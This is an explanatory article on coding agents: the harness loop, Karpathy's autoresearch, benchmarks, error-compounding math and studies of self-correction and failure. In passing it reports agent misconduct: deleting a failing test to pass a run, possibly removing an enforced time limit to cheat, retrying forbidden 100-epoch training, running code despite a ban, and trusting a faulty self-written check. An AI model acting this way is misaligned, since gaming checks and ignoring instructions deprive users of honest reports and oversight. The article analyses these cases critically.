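# How coding agents recover from failed runs, and what the harness around the model contributes

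## The loop an agent runs, and the harness around the model

A coding agent is a system that does software work by letting a large language model choose each action. Someone gives it a task, such as fixing a bug or speeding up a training script, and the agent reads files, edits them, runs programs and responds to their output, sometimes for hours without further help. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are two well-known examples. Programs often fail during development because the code does not compile, a test reports an error, or a job runs out of memory. Whether and how the agent recovers depends partly on the model and partly on the software around it, called the harness. When an agent does recover, it is rarely obvious how much each contributed.

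### Text in, text out

By itself, a language model turns text into more text. Software converts the input into tokens, which are whole numbers that each stand for a word or part of a word. The model produces more tokens one at a time, and software converts them back into text. The model cannot open a file or start a program. It also retains nothing from one call to the next, so if the tenth call needs to take into account an error message from the ninth, something outside the model has to include that message in the tenth input.

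The harness (sometimes called a "scaffold") is all the software around the model that builds its input, executes its requests, returns the results and ends the work. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) gives an inside account of OpenAI's harness, Codex. Codex first assembles an input from general instructions, a list of available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, the current directory and the user's request. The model replies with either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to do something. In Bolin's example, the user wants a diagram added to a project's README file, and the model calls a tool named `shell` with the command `cat README.md` and the directory to run it in. Codex runs the command, appends the call and the resulting text (the observation) to the input, and sends the whole input to the model again.

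OpenAI's interface can store the conversation on its servers so that the harness doesn't have to resend it. Codex doesn't use this option, partly to serve customers who do not want OpenAI to keep their data, so every request carries the full history. The total amount of text sent therefore grows with the square of the number of calls. If each call adds *k* tokens, the *n*th input is about *nk* tokens long and all *n* inputs together come to *kn*(*n* + 1)/2. At 2,000 tokens a call, the hundredth input would hold 200,000 tokens and the total would be about 10 million. With caching, the computation needed to run the model grows only linearly, because the server can reuse its earlier work as long as each new input begins with an exact copy of the previous one.

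This is a reason for the harness to append to the record rather than change earlier entries, so an error message normally stays there, next to the mistaken edit that caused it. It can't stay indefinitely, because every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call (Bolin counts input and output together), and a long record eventually has to be shortened to fit through context management.

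In pseudocode, the loop looks like this:

```
record = instructions + tool descriptions + task

repeat:
    input = fit(record, context_window)         # harness
    reply = model(input)                        # model
    append reply to record                      # harness

    if reply contains no tool call:
        stop                                    # model has finished

    for each call in reply:
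        observation = execute(call)             # harness
        append observation to record            # harness

    if a limit on steps, time or cost is reached:
        stop                                    # harness
```

This loop treats an error like any other result. When a program crashes, the harness appends the program's output and calls the model again. If the agent recovers, it is because of what the model produces in that next call, or because someone has added code to the loop to handle failures separately.

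One pass through the loop is a step. An attempt is an agent's work on one task from start to end, and a trajectory is the record of that attempt. Attempts vary widely in length, even in the same harness. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models the same large programming tasks in the same harness, and the average number of model calls per task ranged from 15 for GPT 5 mini to 475 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The harness allowed up to 1,000 steps and six hours, so most of the difference probably comes from how soon each model marked the task as finished.

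### Where the loop comes from

Engineers usually trace this loop to ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", a method that Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, proposed for language models in general. Their notation is handy. At time *t* the agent receives an observation *o<sub>t</sub>* and picks an action *a<sub>t</sub>* on the basis of its context, which is everything so far:

*c<sub>t</sub>* = (*o*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *o*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *o<sub>t</sub>*)

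Earlier systems, such as OpenAI's WebGPT, already had a model operate a text interface to the web. Yao and colleagues enlarged the set of possible actions *A* by adding the space of language *L*, so that the agent chooses from *A* ∪ *L*. An action from *L*, called a "thought", changes nothing in the outside world and returns no observation, but it is added to the context the model uses to choose its next action. For instance, after a failed search, the model can write that the page does not contain the answer and that another query might find it, before issuing that query.

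None of the ReAct experiments involved programming. They used PaLM-540B, a Google model far weaker than those of 2026, prompted with a few handwritten worked examples. On HotpotQA, whose questions require reading several Wikipedia passages, ReAct answered 27.4% correctly, compared with 25.7% for acting without thoughts and 29.4% for reasoning without actions. On the fact-checking set Fever, ReAct came first with 60.9%, followed by acting alone with 58.9% and reasoning alone with 56.3%. The gains were larger on two interactive tasks, where ReAct beat systems trained specifically for such tasks by 34 percentage points in a text game and 10 in a simulated web shop.

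The case for the loop on question answering was fairly thin in 2022, and the ReAct paper also documents the loop's characteristic weakness. Yao and colleagues read 50 failed HotpotQA trajectories and attributed 47% of the failures to faulty reasoning. That category includes a pattern they found to be specific to ReAct, in which the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions and never broke out of the cycle. A coding agent that repeats a failing command is stuck in much the same way. In another 23% of the failures, a search had returned nothing useful and the model struggled to recover.

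Coding agents still use the ReAct format with newer models. Codex stores the model's reasoning as separate items in the record and sends them back with each request. The maintainers of SWE-bench, a family of coding benchmarks, compare models with a small harness named mini-SWE-agent, which they describe as "just a simple ReAct agent loop". It gives the model no special tools, only the ability to run shell commands.

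### What counts as harness

Most harnesses contain a good deal more than that. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design, define an agent as a pair of model and harness, and split the harness into six components:

- an observation interface, which turns raw output such as logs and file differences into text for the model
- a context manager, which selects what enters each input
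- a control loop, which schedules steps, retries and stopping
- an action interface, which translates the model's replies into commands
- a store for files, plans, logs and saved states
- a layer for verification and governance, which covers tests, permissions, budgets and the undoing of changes

Mini-SWE-agent has very little in the last of these, and commercial harnesses often have a lot.

Guo and colleagues stress that "a proposal is not an executed action". The model can only propose actions. The harness controls whether a command runs, with what permissions, for how long, and how much of its output the model receives. However, a harness cannot correctly diagnose an unfamiliar bug without calling a model.

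Written instructions don't fit neatly into either the model or the harness. They usually ship with the harness, but because they are plain text, they can only influence what the model does, not enforce it. Codex, for example, comes with instruction files for particular models, such as GPT-5.2-Codex. Changing the harness therefore often changes the instructions too, and a difference in results may come from either.

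### Failed runs and failed attempts

"The agent failed" can mean that a run failed or that an attempt failed. A run is one execution of a program the agent started, such as a test suite, a build or a training job, and it fails when it crashes or reports errors. An attempt fails when the work ends with the task undone.

Failed runs are ordinary and often useful. Programmers often begin fixing a bug by writing a test that reproduces it, and if that test passes before the fix, it doesn't capture the bug. A successful attempt may contain dozens of crashes. A more troubling case is an attempt that fails even though every run succeeded, because the agent only checked things that happened to work. Benchmarks expose this with hidden tests that the agent never sees. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 produced programs that passed at least 95% of the hidden tests on 3% of ProgramBench's tasks. Yang and colleagues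 still counted each as unresolved, since a single failed test can reveal a fundamental flaw.

Recovery means getting from an error back to a path that completes the task. Making the error message disappear is not enough. An agent can make the run succeed by deleting a failing test, but that leaves the attempt worse off than before.

### One crash, followed through

*autoresearch*, a small project that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, shows the division of labor well because it has so few parts. Karpathy gives a coding agent a script that trains a small language model on a single graphics processor (GPU) and lets the agent try to improve the script overnight. Only three files matter. `prepare.py` holds the data preparation and the scoring function, which the agent must not change. `train.py` holds the model and the training procedure, and the agent may change anything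 in it. `program.md` holds the instructions in English, which the human edits.

Each training job lasts five minutes, which allows about twelve experiments an hour. The score is the number of bits per byte on validation text, that is, text kept out of training:

val_bpb = (total cross-entropy in nats) / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

Cross-entropy measures how badly the trained model predicts the text, so lower is better. Dividing it by ln 2 converts it from nats, the natural-logarithm unit, to bits. Measuring per byte instead of per token keeps the comparison fair when the agent changes the vocabulary.

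The repository contains no harness. Karpathy tells users to start Claude, Codex "or whatever you want" in the folder, switch off the permission checks, and ask the agent to read `program.md`. The model therefore receives its instructions as an observation, like the contents of any other file. Under these instructions, the agent repeatedly edits `train.py`, commits the change to git, launches the job with its output going to a log file, searches the log for the score, and keeps or resets the commit depending on the result.

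Suppose now, as an illustration, that the agent tries a model twice as deep and the GPU runs out of memory.

1. The model comes up with the idea and requests an edit that raises the depth setting from 8 to 16. The harness writes the change to disk. Only the instructions confine the edit to `train.py`.
2. The model requests a commit, because the instructions call for one before each experiment. The harness executes the git command.
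3. The model requests the training job, with the output redirected to the log as instructed, and the harness starts it. The program cannot get the memory it needs, writes an error trace to the log and exits. Since the output went to the log, the observation that comes back is almost empty.
4. The model requests a search of the log for the score. The training script prints its score only at the end, so the search finds nothing. The harness returns this empty result without comment. It is the instructions that equate a missing score with a crash.
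5. The model requests the last 50 lines of the log. The number comes from the instructions, and it keeps a long log from filling the context window while still catching the end of the trace, where Python puts the actual error. The harness returns the lines, including one that reports insufficient GPU memory.
6. The model has to work out what this means, and here it gets no help. It could process fewer examples at a time, which needs less memory, or conclude that a model of this depth does not suit the hardware. The instructions leave the choice to its judgment.
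7. Say the model requests a smaller batch and a second job, and this one finishes. The model compares the new score with the best one so far. If the score is lower, the commit stays. If not, the model requests a reset, and git restores the earlier version of the script. The rule comes from the instructions, the comparison from the model, the execution from the harness.

Each time, the harness executed a command and returned the text. It did not detect crashes. Everything specific to recovery came either from a page of English instructions or from the model's reading of an error trace. The instructions also forbid the agent to stop or to ask a human for input, whereas an ordinary harness would end the attempt at the first reply without a tool call.

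The second job in this illustration also shows that an agent's response to a failure can depend on one sentence in its instructions. *autoresearch* has since served as a test task for other systems, and *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) includes the task description its agents received. Under that description, a job that crashes, runs out of memory, takes too long or yields no readable score is a failed experiment, unless the cause is an obvious bug in the code that can be fixed quickly. A model that is too large arguably doesn't have a bug, so an agent that took this wording strictly would drop the deeper model at step 6 without learning whether a smaller batch could have made it work.

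A reader's commentary titled *karpathy/autoresearch* points out that nothing in the code prevents the agent from cheating. For example, the five-minute limit is enforced inside `train.py`, which the agent edits, so the agent could remove it. The commentator concludes that the prompt is enough of a harness, "at least for this setup and using claude". That fairly describes a setup that worked, but one working setup is weak evidence that instructions are enough in general.

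*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026), a report from industrial use, gives reason to doubt that agents reliably follow their instructions. It describes two systems that extend Karpathy's design to larger training jobs. Their instructions ruled out training for 100 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but the agent tried it again at least six times. In one of the systems, code automatically undid the agent's change after a configuration ran out of memory, as it did on 4 of 21 iterations in one series, so this reset didn't depend on the model's compliance. The researchers considered this approach impractical for their other system, where an iteration costs hundreds of dollars rather than a few.

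### The benchmarks

Nobody can measure a harness's contribution from anecdotes like these, so researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic tests. They usually report the pass rate, the share of tasks whose final result passes those tests. Four benchmarks come up repeatedly.

**SWE-bench Verified** consists of 500 tasks drawn from real software projects. In each, the agent receives a project and a description of a problem, and has to change the code to fix it. Human annotators, in a collaboration with OpenAI, checked that the descriptions were clear and the tasks solvable. The strongest models now solve nearly all of the tasks. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which the testing company has since archived, listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.00% on September 1, 2026, with only mini-SWE-agent as the harness. A better harness could raise that score by at most three percentage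 points.

**SWE-bench Pro**, from the company Scale AI, is a harder successor to SWE-bench. Deng and Da (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, collected 1,865 problems from 41 actively maintained projects. Many of these problems would take a professional hours or days and require changes to several files. The models tested in September 2025, all in the same harness, solved fewer than 45% of the problems on a single attempt.

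**Terminal-Bench** tests agents on a broad range of command-line tasks, from compiling code to training models and configuring systems. Version 2.0 has 89 handmade tasks, each with an instruction, a container (an isolated software environment), a test suite and a reference solution (*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, 2026). Terminal-Bench's creators also released a reference harness, Terminus 2, which works with any model.

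ProgramBench tests whether an agent can rebuild an entire program. The agent receives a working executable and its documentation, without source code or internet access, and must write new code that behaves the same way. The 200 tasks range from small utilities to the database SQLite and the video tool FFmpeg, with a median of 770 hidden tests per task. Yang and colleagues chose mini-SWE-agent as the harness because it adds so little to the model. None of the nine models they tested in May 2026 fully resolved any task.

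## Why a model fails at long software tasks when nothing checks its work

Writers on agents often say that the model alone is not enough. Guo and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient, because a model by itself does not determine how to validate its work or recover from a failure. Zhong and Zhu (2026), in *AI Harness Engineering*, go further, arguing that people often blame the model for failures caused by missing support around it. Their demonstration covers a single task and mainly shows that richer harnesses leave better records of what the agent did, such as verification reports. It does not show that agents complete more tasks with richer harnesses.

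Whether the claim is true depends on what "alone" means. The model may have no tools, be able to read and edit files but not run anything, or work in a minimal loop with only a shell.

### What "the model alone" can mean

A model with no tools receives the problem and some code in one input and has to answer with a finished patch. In *SWE-bench* (2023), the paper that introduced the benchmark, Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of the tasks this way. A keyword search chose which files to include, and it found at least one of the right ones in only about 35% of tasks. Allowing more text raised that share to 58%, but Claude 2 then resolved only 1.22% of the tasks. *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (2026) supplied the relevant code, and models still failed when they had to produce the fix in one go. It cites 22% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best closed model on a similar test. The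 claim that models fail when nothing checks their work holds up best when "nothing" means no tools at all, although all of these models are well behind those of December 2026.

A model that can read and edit code but not run it can solve nearly as many SWE-bench tasks as one that can. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, gave 200 of these tasks to three agents and varied only whether the agents were allowed to run code. Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 4.5) and Codex (with GPT-5.2) solved on average 1.25 percentage points fewer tasks when they were not allowed to run tests or scripts. OpenCode, with the much weaker Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, solved about 10% either way. Claude Code sometimes ran code despite the ban, so the researchers repeated half of its tasks with the test commands blocked, and it solved 63% instead of 67%.

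None of these differences was statistically significant, but with 100 tasks per comparison the experiment could have missed a real loss of several points. The tasks were also short. On SWE-bench Verified, 62 of the 100 reference fixes change a single block of code, and the two commercial agents finished more than half of their attempts with one edit. So the result refutes the claim for small repairs but provides little evidence about work that takes hundreds of steps.

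Claude Opus 5 scored 97% on SWE-bench Verified with mini-SWE-agent, a minimal loop with a shell, so a model in such a loop can clearly fix bugs of the size found in that benchmark. Whether it can write whole programs is still an open question. Models scored zero on ProgramBench in May 2026 with the same harness, but those scores don't show whether the models or the harness caused the failures. The shell also lets the model run its code, so its work is not unchecked in this setup.

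The case that an unchecked model will fail at long tasks rests more on an argument about how errors accumulate than on direct experiments.

### The compounding argument

Suppose that a task takes *n* steps, that every step has to be right, that each one succeeds with the same probability *p* regardless of what happened before, and that nobody ever repairs an error. The chance of completing the task is then

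P(success) = *p*<sup>*n*</sup>

If a model gets each step right 98% of the time, errors are independent, and any uncorrected error ruins the result, it will complete a 100-step task about 13% of the time.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, note that similar assumptions appear in a 2023 talk by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which included a slide declaring such models "doomed". They draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula by solving it for length. The number of steps at which the chance of success falls to *s* is

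*H<sub>s</sub>* = ln *s* / ln *p*

The model therefore has even odds of success over 35 steps at *p* = 0.98, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. Raising accuracy per step from 0.98 to 0.999, a gain of about two percentage points that would look trivial on a short test, lets the model take twenty times as many steps at the same odds.

Both conclusions depend on the premises, and the premise that errors are final is clearly wrong for an agent that sees the results of its actions. Let *r* be the share of errors that the agent catches and repairs. A step now leaves lasting damage with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*), so

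P(success) = [1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)]<sup>*n*</sup>

If *r*, the share of errors that get repaired, is 80%, the chance that a step leaves an unrepaired error drops from 2% to 0.4%. The chance of completing 100 steps without one is then 0.996<sup>100</sup>, or about 67%. Repairs add steps, but a hundred steps produce only two errors on average, and if each takes two extra steps to repair, the chance falls only to 66%.

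One source of realistic values for the repair rate *r* is *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which counted 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded attempts at desktop and web tasks and checked which errors the agents repaired without help. These were not coding tasks, so the table below only illustrates how much the repair rate matters. It still assumes 98% per step and 100 steps.

| Share of errors repaired | Where the share comes from | Chance of completing the task |
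|---|---|---|
| 0% | errors are final | 13% |
| 32.8% | GPT-5, web tasks | 26% |
| 45.6% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, desktop tasks | 33% |
| 60.9% | Kimi K2.5, desktop tasks | 46% |
| 65.9% | Claude Sonnet 4.5, desktop tasks | 50% |
| 80% | assumed | 67% |
| 95% | assumed | 90% |

A model that makes few errors is not necessarily good at repairing them. In *Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Schweim and Ahmad (2026) tested models on chains of tasks with checkable answers. They found that how long a chain a model could handle was only partly correlated with how well it recovered from errors. GPT-5 was best at both, but some smaller models recovered well even though they could handle only moderately long chains.

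The premise that every step has to be right is also too strict. In Duan and colleagues' data, agents completed 20.6% of the tasks in which they made errors and repaired none of them, so some errors evidently do not matter. Agents completed 60.0% when they repaired all their errors, but only 18.0% when they repaired some, which is no better than repairing none. The 18.0% figure fits the compounding argument fairly well, since one lasting error is enough to make the task fail. It could also mean that attempts with several errors were at harder tasks.

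### How earlier errors affect later ones

The remaining premise is that each step has the same chance of success whatever came before. Sinha and colleagues tested it with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn it gets one word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. The researchers scored a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong.

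The experiment tested open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake, and accuracy on individual turns kept falling as the conversation went on.

The drop in accuracy could have come from the growing length of the input or from the model's own earlier mistakes in it. To separate the two explanations, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was still lower than at the first turn, which is the effect of length. As they put more errors into the history, accuracy fell further, although the length stayed the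 same. They call this second effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because models learn in training to produce a likely continuation of their input, and another mistake is a likely continuation of a history full of mistakes.

Larger models such as Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors, but they got worse as the share of errors in that history rose.

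With reasoning switched on, so that they wrote out intermediate steps before answering, the Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the history contained, even if every earlier answer in it was wrong. Reasoning also helped models perform more additions in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. The maximum was 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get past six.

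Self-conditioning may still be a problem for coding agents. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations for the models' immunity to it, but their experiment doesn't distinguish between them. One is that reinforcement learning trains models to succeed at tasks instead of continuing the text, which would carry over to coding. The other is that the reasoning from earlier turns had been removed from the history, so the model approached each turn afresh. This wouldn't apply to Codex, which sends the earlier reasoning back with every request.

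Evidence from more realistic tasks is only suggestive. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that roughly 20% to 48% in each resembled self-conditioning, with agents repeating earlier mistakes until the attempt failed. They acknowledge that it is hard to determine objectively which steps in such tasks are correct. An agent may also repeat a mistake because it cannot find a better approach.

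*5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks*, however, reports that agents' failure rate falls as a task goes on. The essay draws on its author's experience at METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. The fall may be partly a selection effect, since hopeless attempts tend to fail early. The essay adds that long tasks differ from short ones in more than length, since they are often less clearly defined, for example, and require the agent to budget its time.

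Past errors may help an agent if it has dealt with them. Among the agents that Duan and colleagues studied, those that had repaired one error repaired 76.0% of later errors of the same type, against 47.5% of later errors of other types. The gap may just reflect that some types are easier to repair. Still, errors are not independent, since an earlier one can make later success more or less likely, and an error left uncorrected in the record probably does more harm than one followed by its repair.

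### Rereading without running

The repair rate *r* therefore matters a great deal, and a model could in principle raise it just by rereading its work. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They asked models to answer a question, review the answer, and answer again with no outside information, which they called intrinsic self-correction. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, two rounds of this lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 95.5% to 89.0% and GPT-3.5's from 75.9% to 74.7%. Earlier papers had reported gains, but their experiments used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. When Huang and colleagues also used the correct answers this way, accuracy rose to 97.5% for GPT-4 and 84.3% for GPT-3.5.

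A little algebra shows why this makes such a difference. Say the first answers are right with probability *a*, and the review spoils a share *d* of the right ones and fixes a share *c* of the wrong ones. Accuracy improves only if

*c* / *d* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

At GPT-4's 95.5% accuracy, the right-hand side is about 21. If the review spoils just 5% of the right answers, it lowers accuracy even if it fixes every wrong one. Stopping at the correct answer sets *d* to zero, so any fix is a gain. The more accurate a model's first answers are, the more important it is to identify which ones to leave unchanged.

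Those models were from 2023, and later work is slightly more favorable to self-correction. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that correction methods, some of which use outside help, can improve accuracy, especially on complex reasoning, but that reasoning models gained little from them. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) had OpenAI's o3-mini revise its own reasoning on coding tasks. It solved two of the 26 tasks it had previously failed, one of them only after receiving hints about what kind of flaw to look for. The paper calls self-correction effective because the reasoning became more orderly, but one unaided fix in 26 is not much for someone who needs working code. Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck their running totals in every turn. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

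*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) separates self-correction into detecting an error, locating it and correcting it. In its tests of fairly old models, weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model. The paper proposes that strong models make fewer but "deeper" errors. If so, better models would not necessarily be better at correcting the errors they still make. *The Horizon Gap*, a survey from August 2026, takes this possibility seriously and still regards intrinsic self-correction as unreliable.

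All of these experiments predate the models of late 2026, and they may understate how well reasoning models correct their own mistakes. Such a model can catch and fix a mistake before it gives its first answer, and comparing its first and second answers would miss that. The high scores of agents that could not run code are consistent with this. Still, the experiments suggest that asking a model to review its answer afterwards adds little.

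### What a failed run adds

Rereading its own work gives a model no new information. Suppose it wrongly believes that a library function returns a list. It writes the code on that belief and reviews it on the same belief, so it misses the mistake. When the program runs and crashes, the error message shows that in the installed version of the library, the function returns something else. A failed run is also evidence that something needs changing, so the model is less likely to spoil correct work, and the error trace often points to where the problem is.

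An error message usually doesn't explain the cause of a failure. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) had models write short programs, ran the tests, and returned the error message so that the model could explain the fault and try again. They compared this with using the same number of tries to write new programs. For GPT-4, ten first drafts with one repair each did 5% better than twenty fresh drafts, while two first drafts with ten repairs each did 3% worse than fresh drafts. Diagnosis was the weak point. When human programmers explained the fault instead of GPT-4, the share of repairs that passed the tests rose from 33.3% to 52.6%.

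A test result is also only as reliable as the test. If an agent forgets that a function may receive an empty list, both its fix and its test may ignore that case. In *ExecCritic*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by having a separate agent write the test from the problem description, without seeing the fix. The harness accepted the test only if it failed on the original code, and the repairing agent could not alter it. In one task from the web framework Django, the first fix did not handle an empty list. The independent test failed, and the agent corrected the condition.

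The researchers then varied who wrote the tests. The table gives pass rates in percent.

| Repairing model and benchmark | No tests | Tests by Qwen-3.5-35B | Tests by GPT-5.6 | Benchmark's own tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, SWE-bench Verified | 81.5 | – | 85.7 | 89.7 |
| GPT-5.6, SWE-bench Pro | 61.6 | – | 62.3 | 73.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-35B, SWE-bench Verified | 61.2 | 57.3 | 65.3 | 69.4 |

The last column uses tests from the benchmark's hidden evaluation, which an agent wouldn't have in practice, but it shows how much a correct failure signal helps a fairly recent model. Agents with tests also got extra chances to revise, which may explain part of the gains but can't explain Qwen's loss of 3.9 points with its own tests. Only 22.2% of Qwen's tests both failed on the original code and passed on the reference fix, compared with 87.8% of GPT-5.6's, so Qwen was often revising its code to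 satisfy a wrong requirement.

This helps to explain why execution made so little difference in Lin and colleagues' study. They looked at the tasks that an agent failed both with and without execution. When the agent had run tests after editing, it saw at least one of its own tests pass in 81% of cases for Claude Code and in every case for Codex. The agents had feedback, but it wrongly indicated that their code worked.

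A bad check can also keep an agent from repairing errors it might otherwise have fixed. *SEAR* (2026) reports a robotics case in which an agent based on a Claude Opus model had to write its own test of whether a robot had placed an object correctly. The agent calibrated the test on 16 examples, including three failures, and in all three the object had not moved. The test later reported success 699 times, and 91% of those reports were wrong. Because the agent used the test's verdict to decide when to stop, 637 tries ended without another attempt to grasp the object. The agent then saved the verdict to memory as a fact, which carried over to every later session. It succeeded 4.6% of the time, while two other agents with the same setup but without that test succeeded 15.5% and 23.6% of the time.

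## How failed attempts unfold, and what the recovered ones do differently

How much harm an error does depends partly on when it happens and how long the agent has to undo it. The most detailed evidence on this comes from *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, July 2026), which annotated more than 63,000 steps from 1,794 attempts at 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. Of these attempts, 610 succeeded and 1,184 failed. They covered seven models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Devstral 2, Kimi K2 Instruct and Qwen3 Coder 480B), each in three harnesses: mini-SWE-agent, Terminus 2, and OpenHands, a larger platform with more tools. Collection began in May 2025, so all of the models are well behind those of December 2026.

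Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, and two people then read each failed attempt and settled the labels. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) of 0.83 for the causes of failure and at least 0.94 for its timing. The description suggests that both worked from the same draft, which would probably have raised their agreement. The study also leaves out attempts that timed out or broke off, and these may include some of the attempts where the agent was most thoroughly stuck.

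### Error, lock-in and first visible sign

The annotators marked up to three steps in each failed attempt:

- the decisive error, *t*<sub>err</sub>, which determined that the attempt failed. They chose it with the whole record in front of them, and it need not be the first error.
- lock-in, *t*<sub>lock</sub>, the step after which they saw no correct recovery.
- the first visible sign, *t*<sub>obs</sub>, where something in the record first reveals the error. Some attempts have none, and it can come before or after lock-in.

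The median decisive error came at step 7, the median lock-in near step 12 and the median first sign near step 16. Since the median failed attempt lasted 27 steps, the decisive error typically came about a quarter of the way through.

These figures seem to give an agent five steps to repair a decisive error. Yet the median recovery window, *t*<sub>lock</sub> − *t*<sub>err</sub>, was a single step. Both numbers can be right, because a median of differences is not a difference of medians. Five invented attempts reproduce the pattern:

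| Attempt | Decisive error | Lock-in | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 15 | 12 |
| B | 5 | 12 | 7 |
| C | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| D | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| E | 20 | 21 | 1 |
| Median | 7 | 12 | 1 |

In the real data, 39.1% of failed attempts had no window, 43.9% had a window of three or more steps, and 20% (239 attempts) had one of more than ten. So a "typical" window of one step describes few attempts well.

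The annotators judged "lock-in" by whether the agent's later actions corrected the error or extended it. They did not test whether the work could still be saved. An agent that never reconsiders its error therefore locks in at once, even if one command could have fixed it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and call the errors only "empirically unrecoverable". The one-step median shows how quickly agents stopped correcting their errors, which may be much sooner than repair became impossible.

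### Two failures, step by step

In one attempt, GPT-5 in Terminus 2 had to build a website inside a git repository. At step 2 it ran a command to find the repository's `.git` folder and move to the folder containing it. The command printed nothing. The agent took this for success, but it was still in `/app`, outside any repository. The search had probably found nothing, and `dirname` had turned the empty result into `.`, the current folder, so the move succeeded without any output.

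At step 6 the agent set up a branch, again saw no output, and began building the site in the wrong place. The annotators marked this step as lock-in. Git normally prints an error when someone runs these commands outside a repository, so the harness may have failed to capture the message, or the published excerpt may omit it. For the next 16 steps the agent wrote pages without seeing an error. At step 23, `git add -A` failed with a "not a git repository" error, 17 steps after lock-in and 21 after the decisive error.

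Checking the current folder at step 3 would have exposed the problem. Even at step 23 the pages still existed, and the agent could presumably have moved them into a repository. This failure was locked in only in the sense that the agent never revisited its assumption.

The second attempt went wrong even though the observations contained enough information. Gemini 2.5 Pro in mini-SWE-agent had to create a shared folder, `/srv/shared`, with particular access rules. It began with `sudo`, which runs commands with administrator rights, and got the reply `sudo: not found`. This means that `sudo` is not installed, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission.

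It then ran `mkdir -p /srv/shared && sudo groupadd research` and got the same error. The shell runs the part after `&&` only if the first part succeeds, so an error about `sudo` implied that `mkdir` had worked. The agent concluded that it had failed, tried a temporary folder, and finally built everything in its home folder. Its last check correctly showed all the access rules in place, but on a folder in the wrong location. That folder belonged to `root`, the administrator account, so the agent apparently had administrator rights all along and never needed `sudo`.

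### What causes decisive errors

Zhao and colleagues sorted the decisive errors into nine types. In the first group, which they call "epistemic", the agent ignored, forgot or misread information it needed and either had or could have got.

| Group | Type of error | Share of failed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of available information (57.9%) | Acts on an unverified assumption | 30.7% |
| | Neglects a stated requirement | 14.9% |
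| | Misreads output or an error message | 4.4% |
| | Continues despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| | Acts before basic checks | 3.7% |
| Lack of competence (32.8%) | Lacks knowledge of the field, tool or interface | 24.0% |
| | Chooses a sound approach but cannot carry it out | 8.8% |
| Environment (9.4%) | Meets an external obstacle | 8.8% |
| | Other | 0.6% |

The researchers infer that agents more often misuse information than lack the ability to solve the task. But these errors are hard to distinguish from errors caused by a lack of knowledge.

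The `sudo` case counts as an unverified assumption, but it could equally be a misread message or a gap in the model's knowledge of how such containers work. The labels also don't show that a reminder to check assumptions would have prevented the errors. A stronger model might make fewer wrong assumptions.

Misuse of information was the largest group of failures in all 21 combinations of model and harness, ranging from 44% for Qwen3 Coder in OpenHands to 80% for Claude Sonnet 4 in Terminus 2. Pass rates ranged from 19% to 45%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest, 19% in mini-SWE-agent, but reached 40% in Terminus 2, whereas Qwen3 Coder stayed between 29% and 31% in all three harnesses. Each pass rate is based on about 85 attempts, so its standard error is roughly five percentage points. Many of the differences between harnesses could be due to chance, though Gemini's probably isn't.

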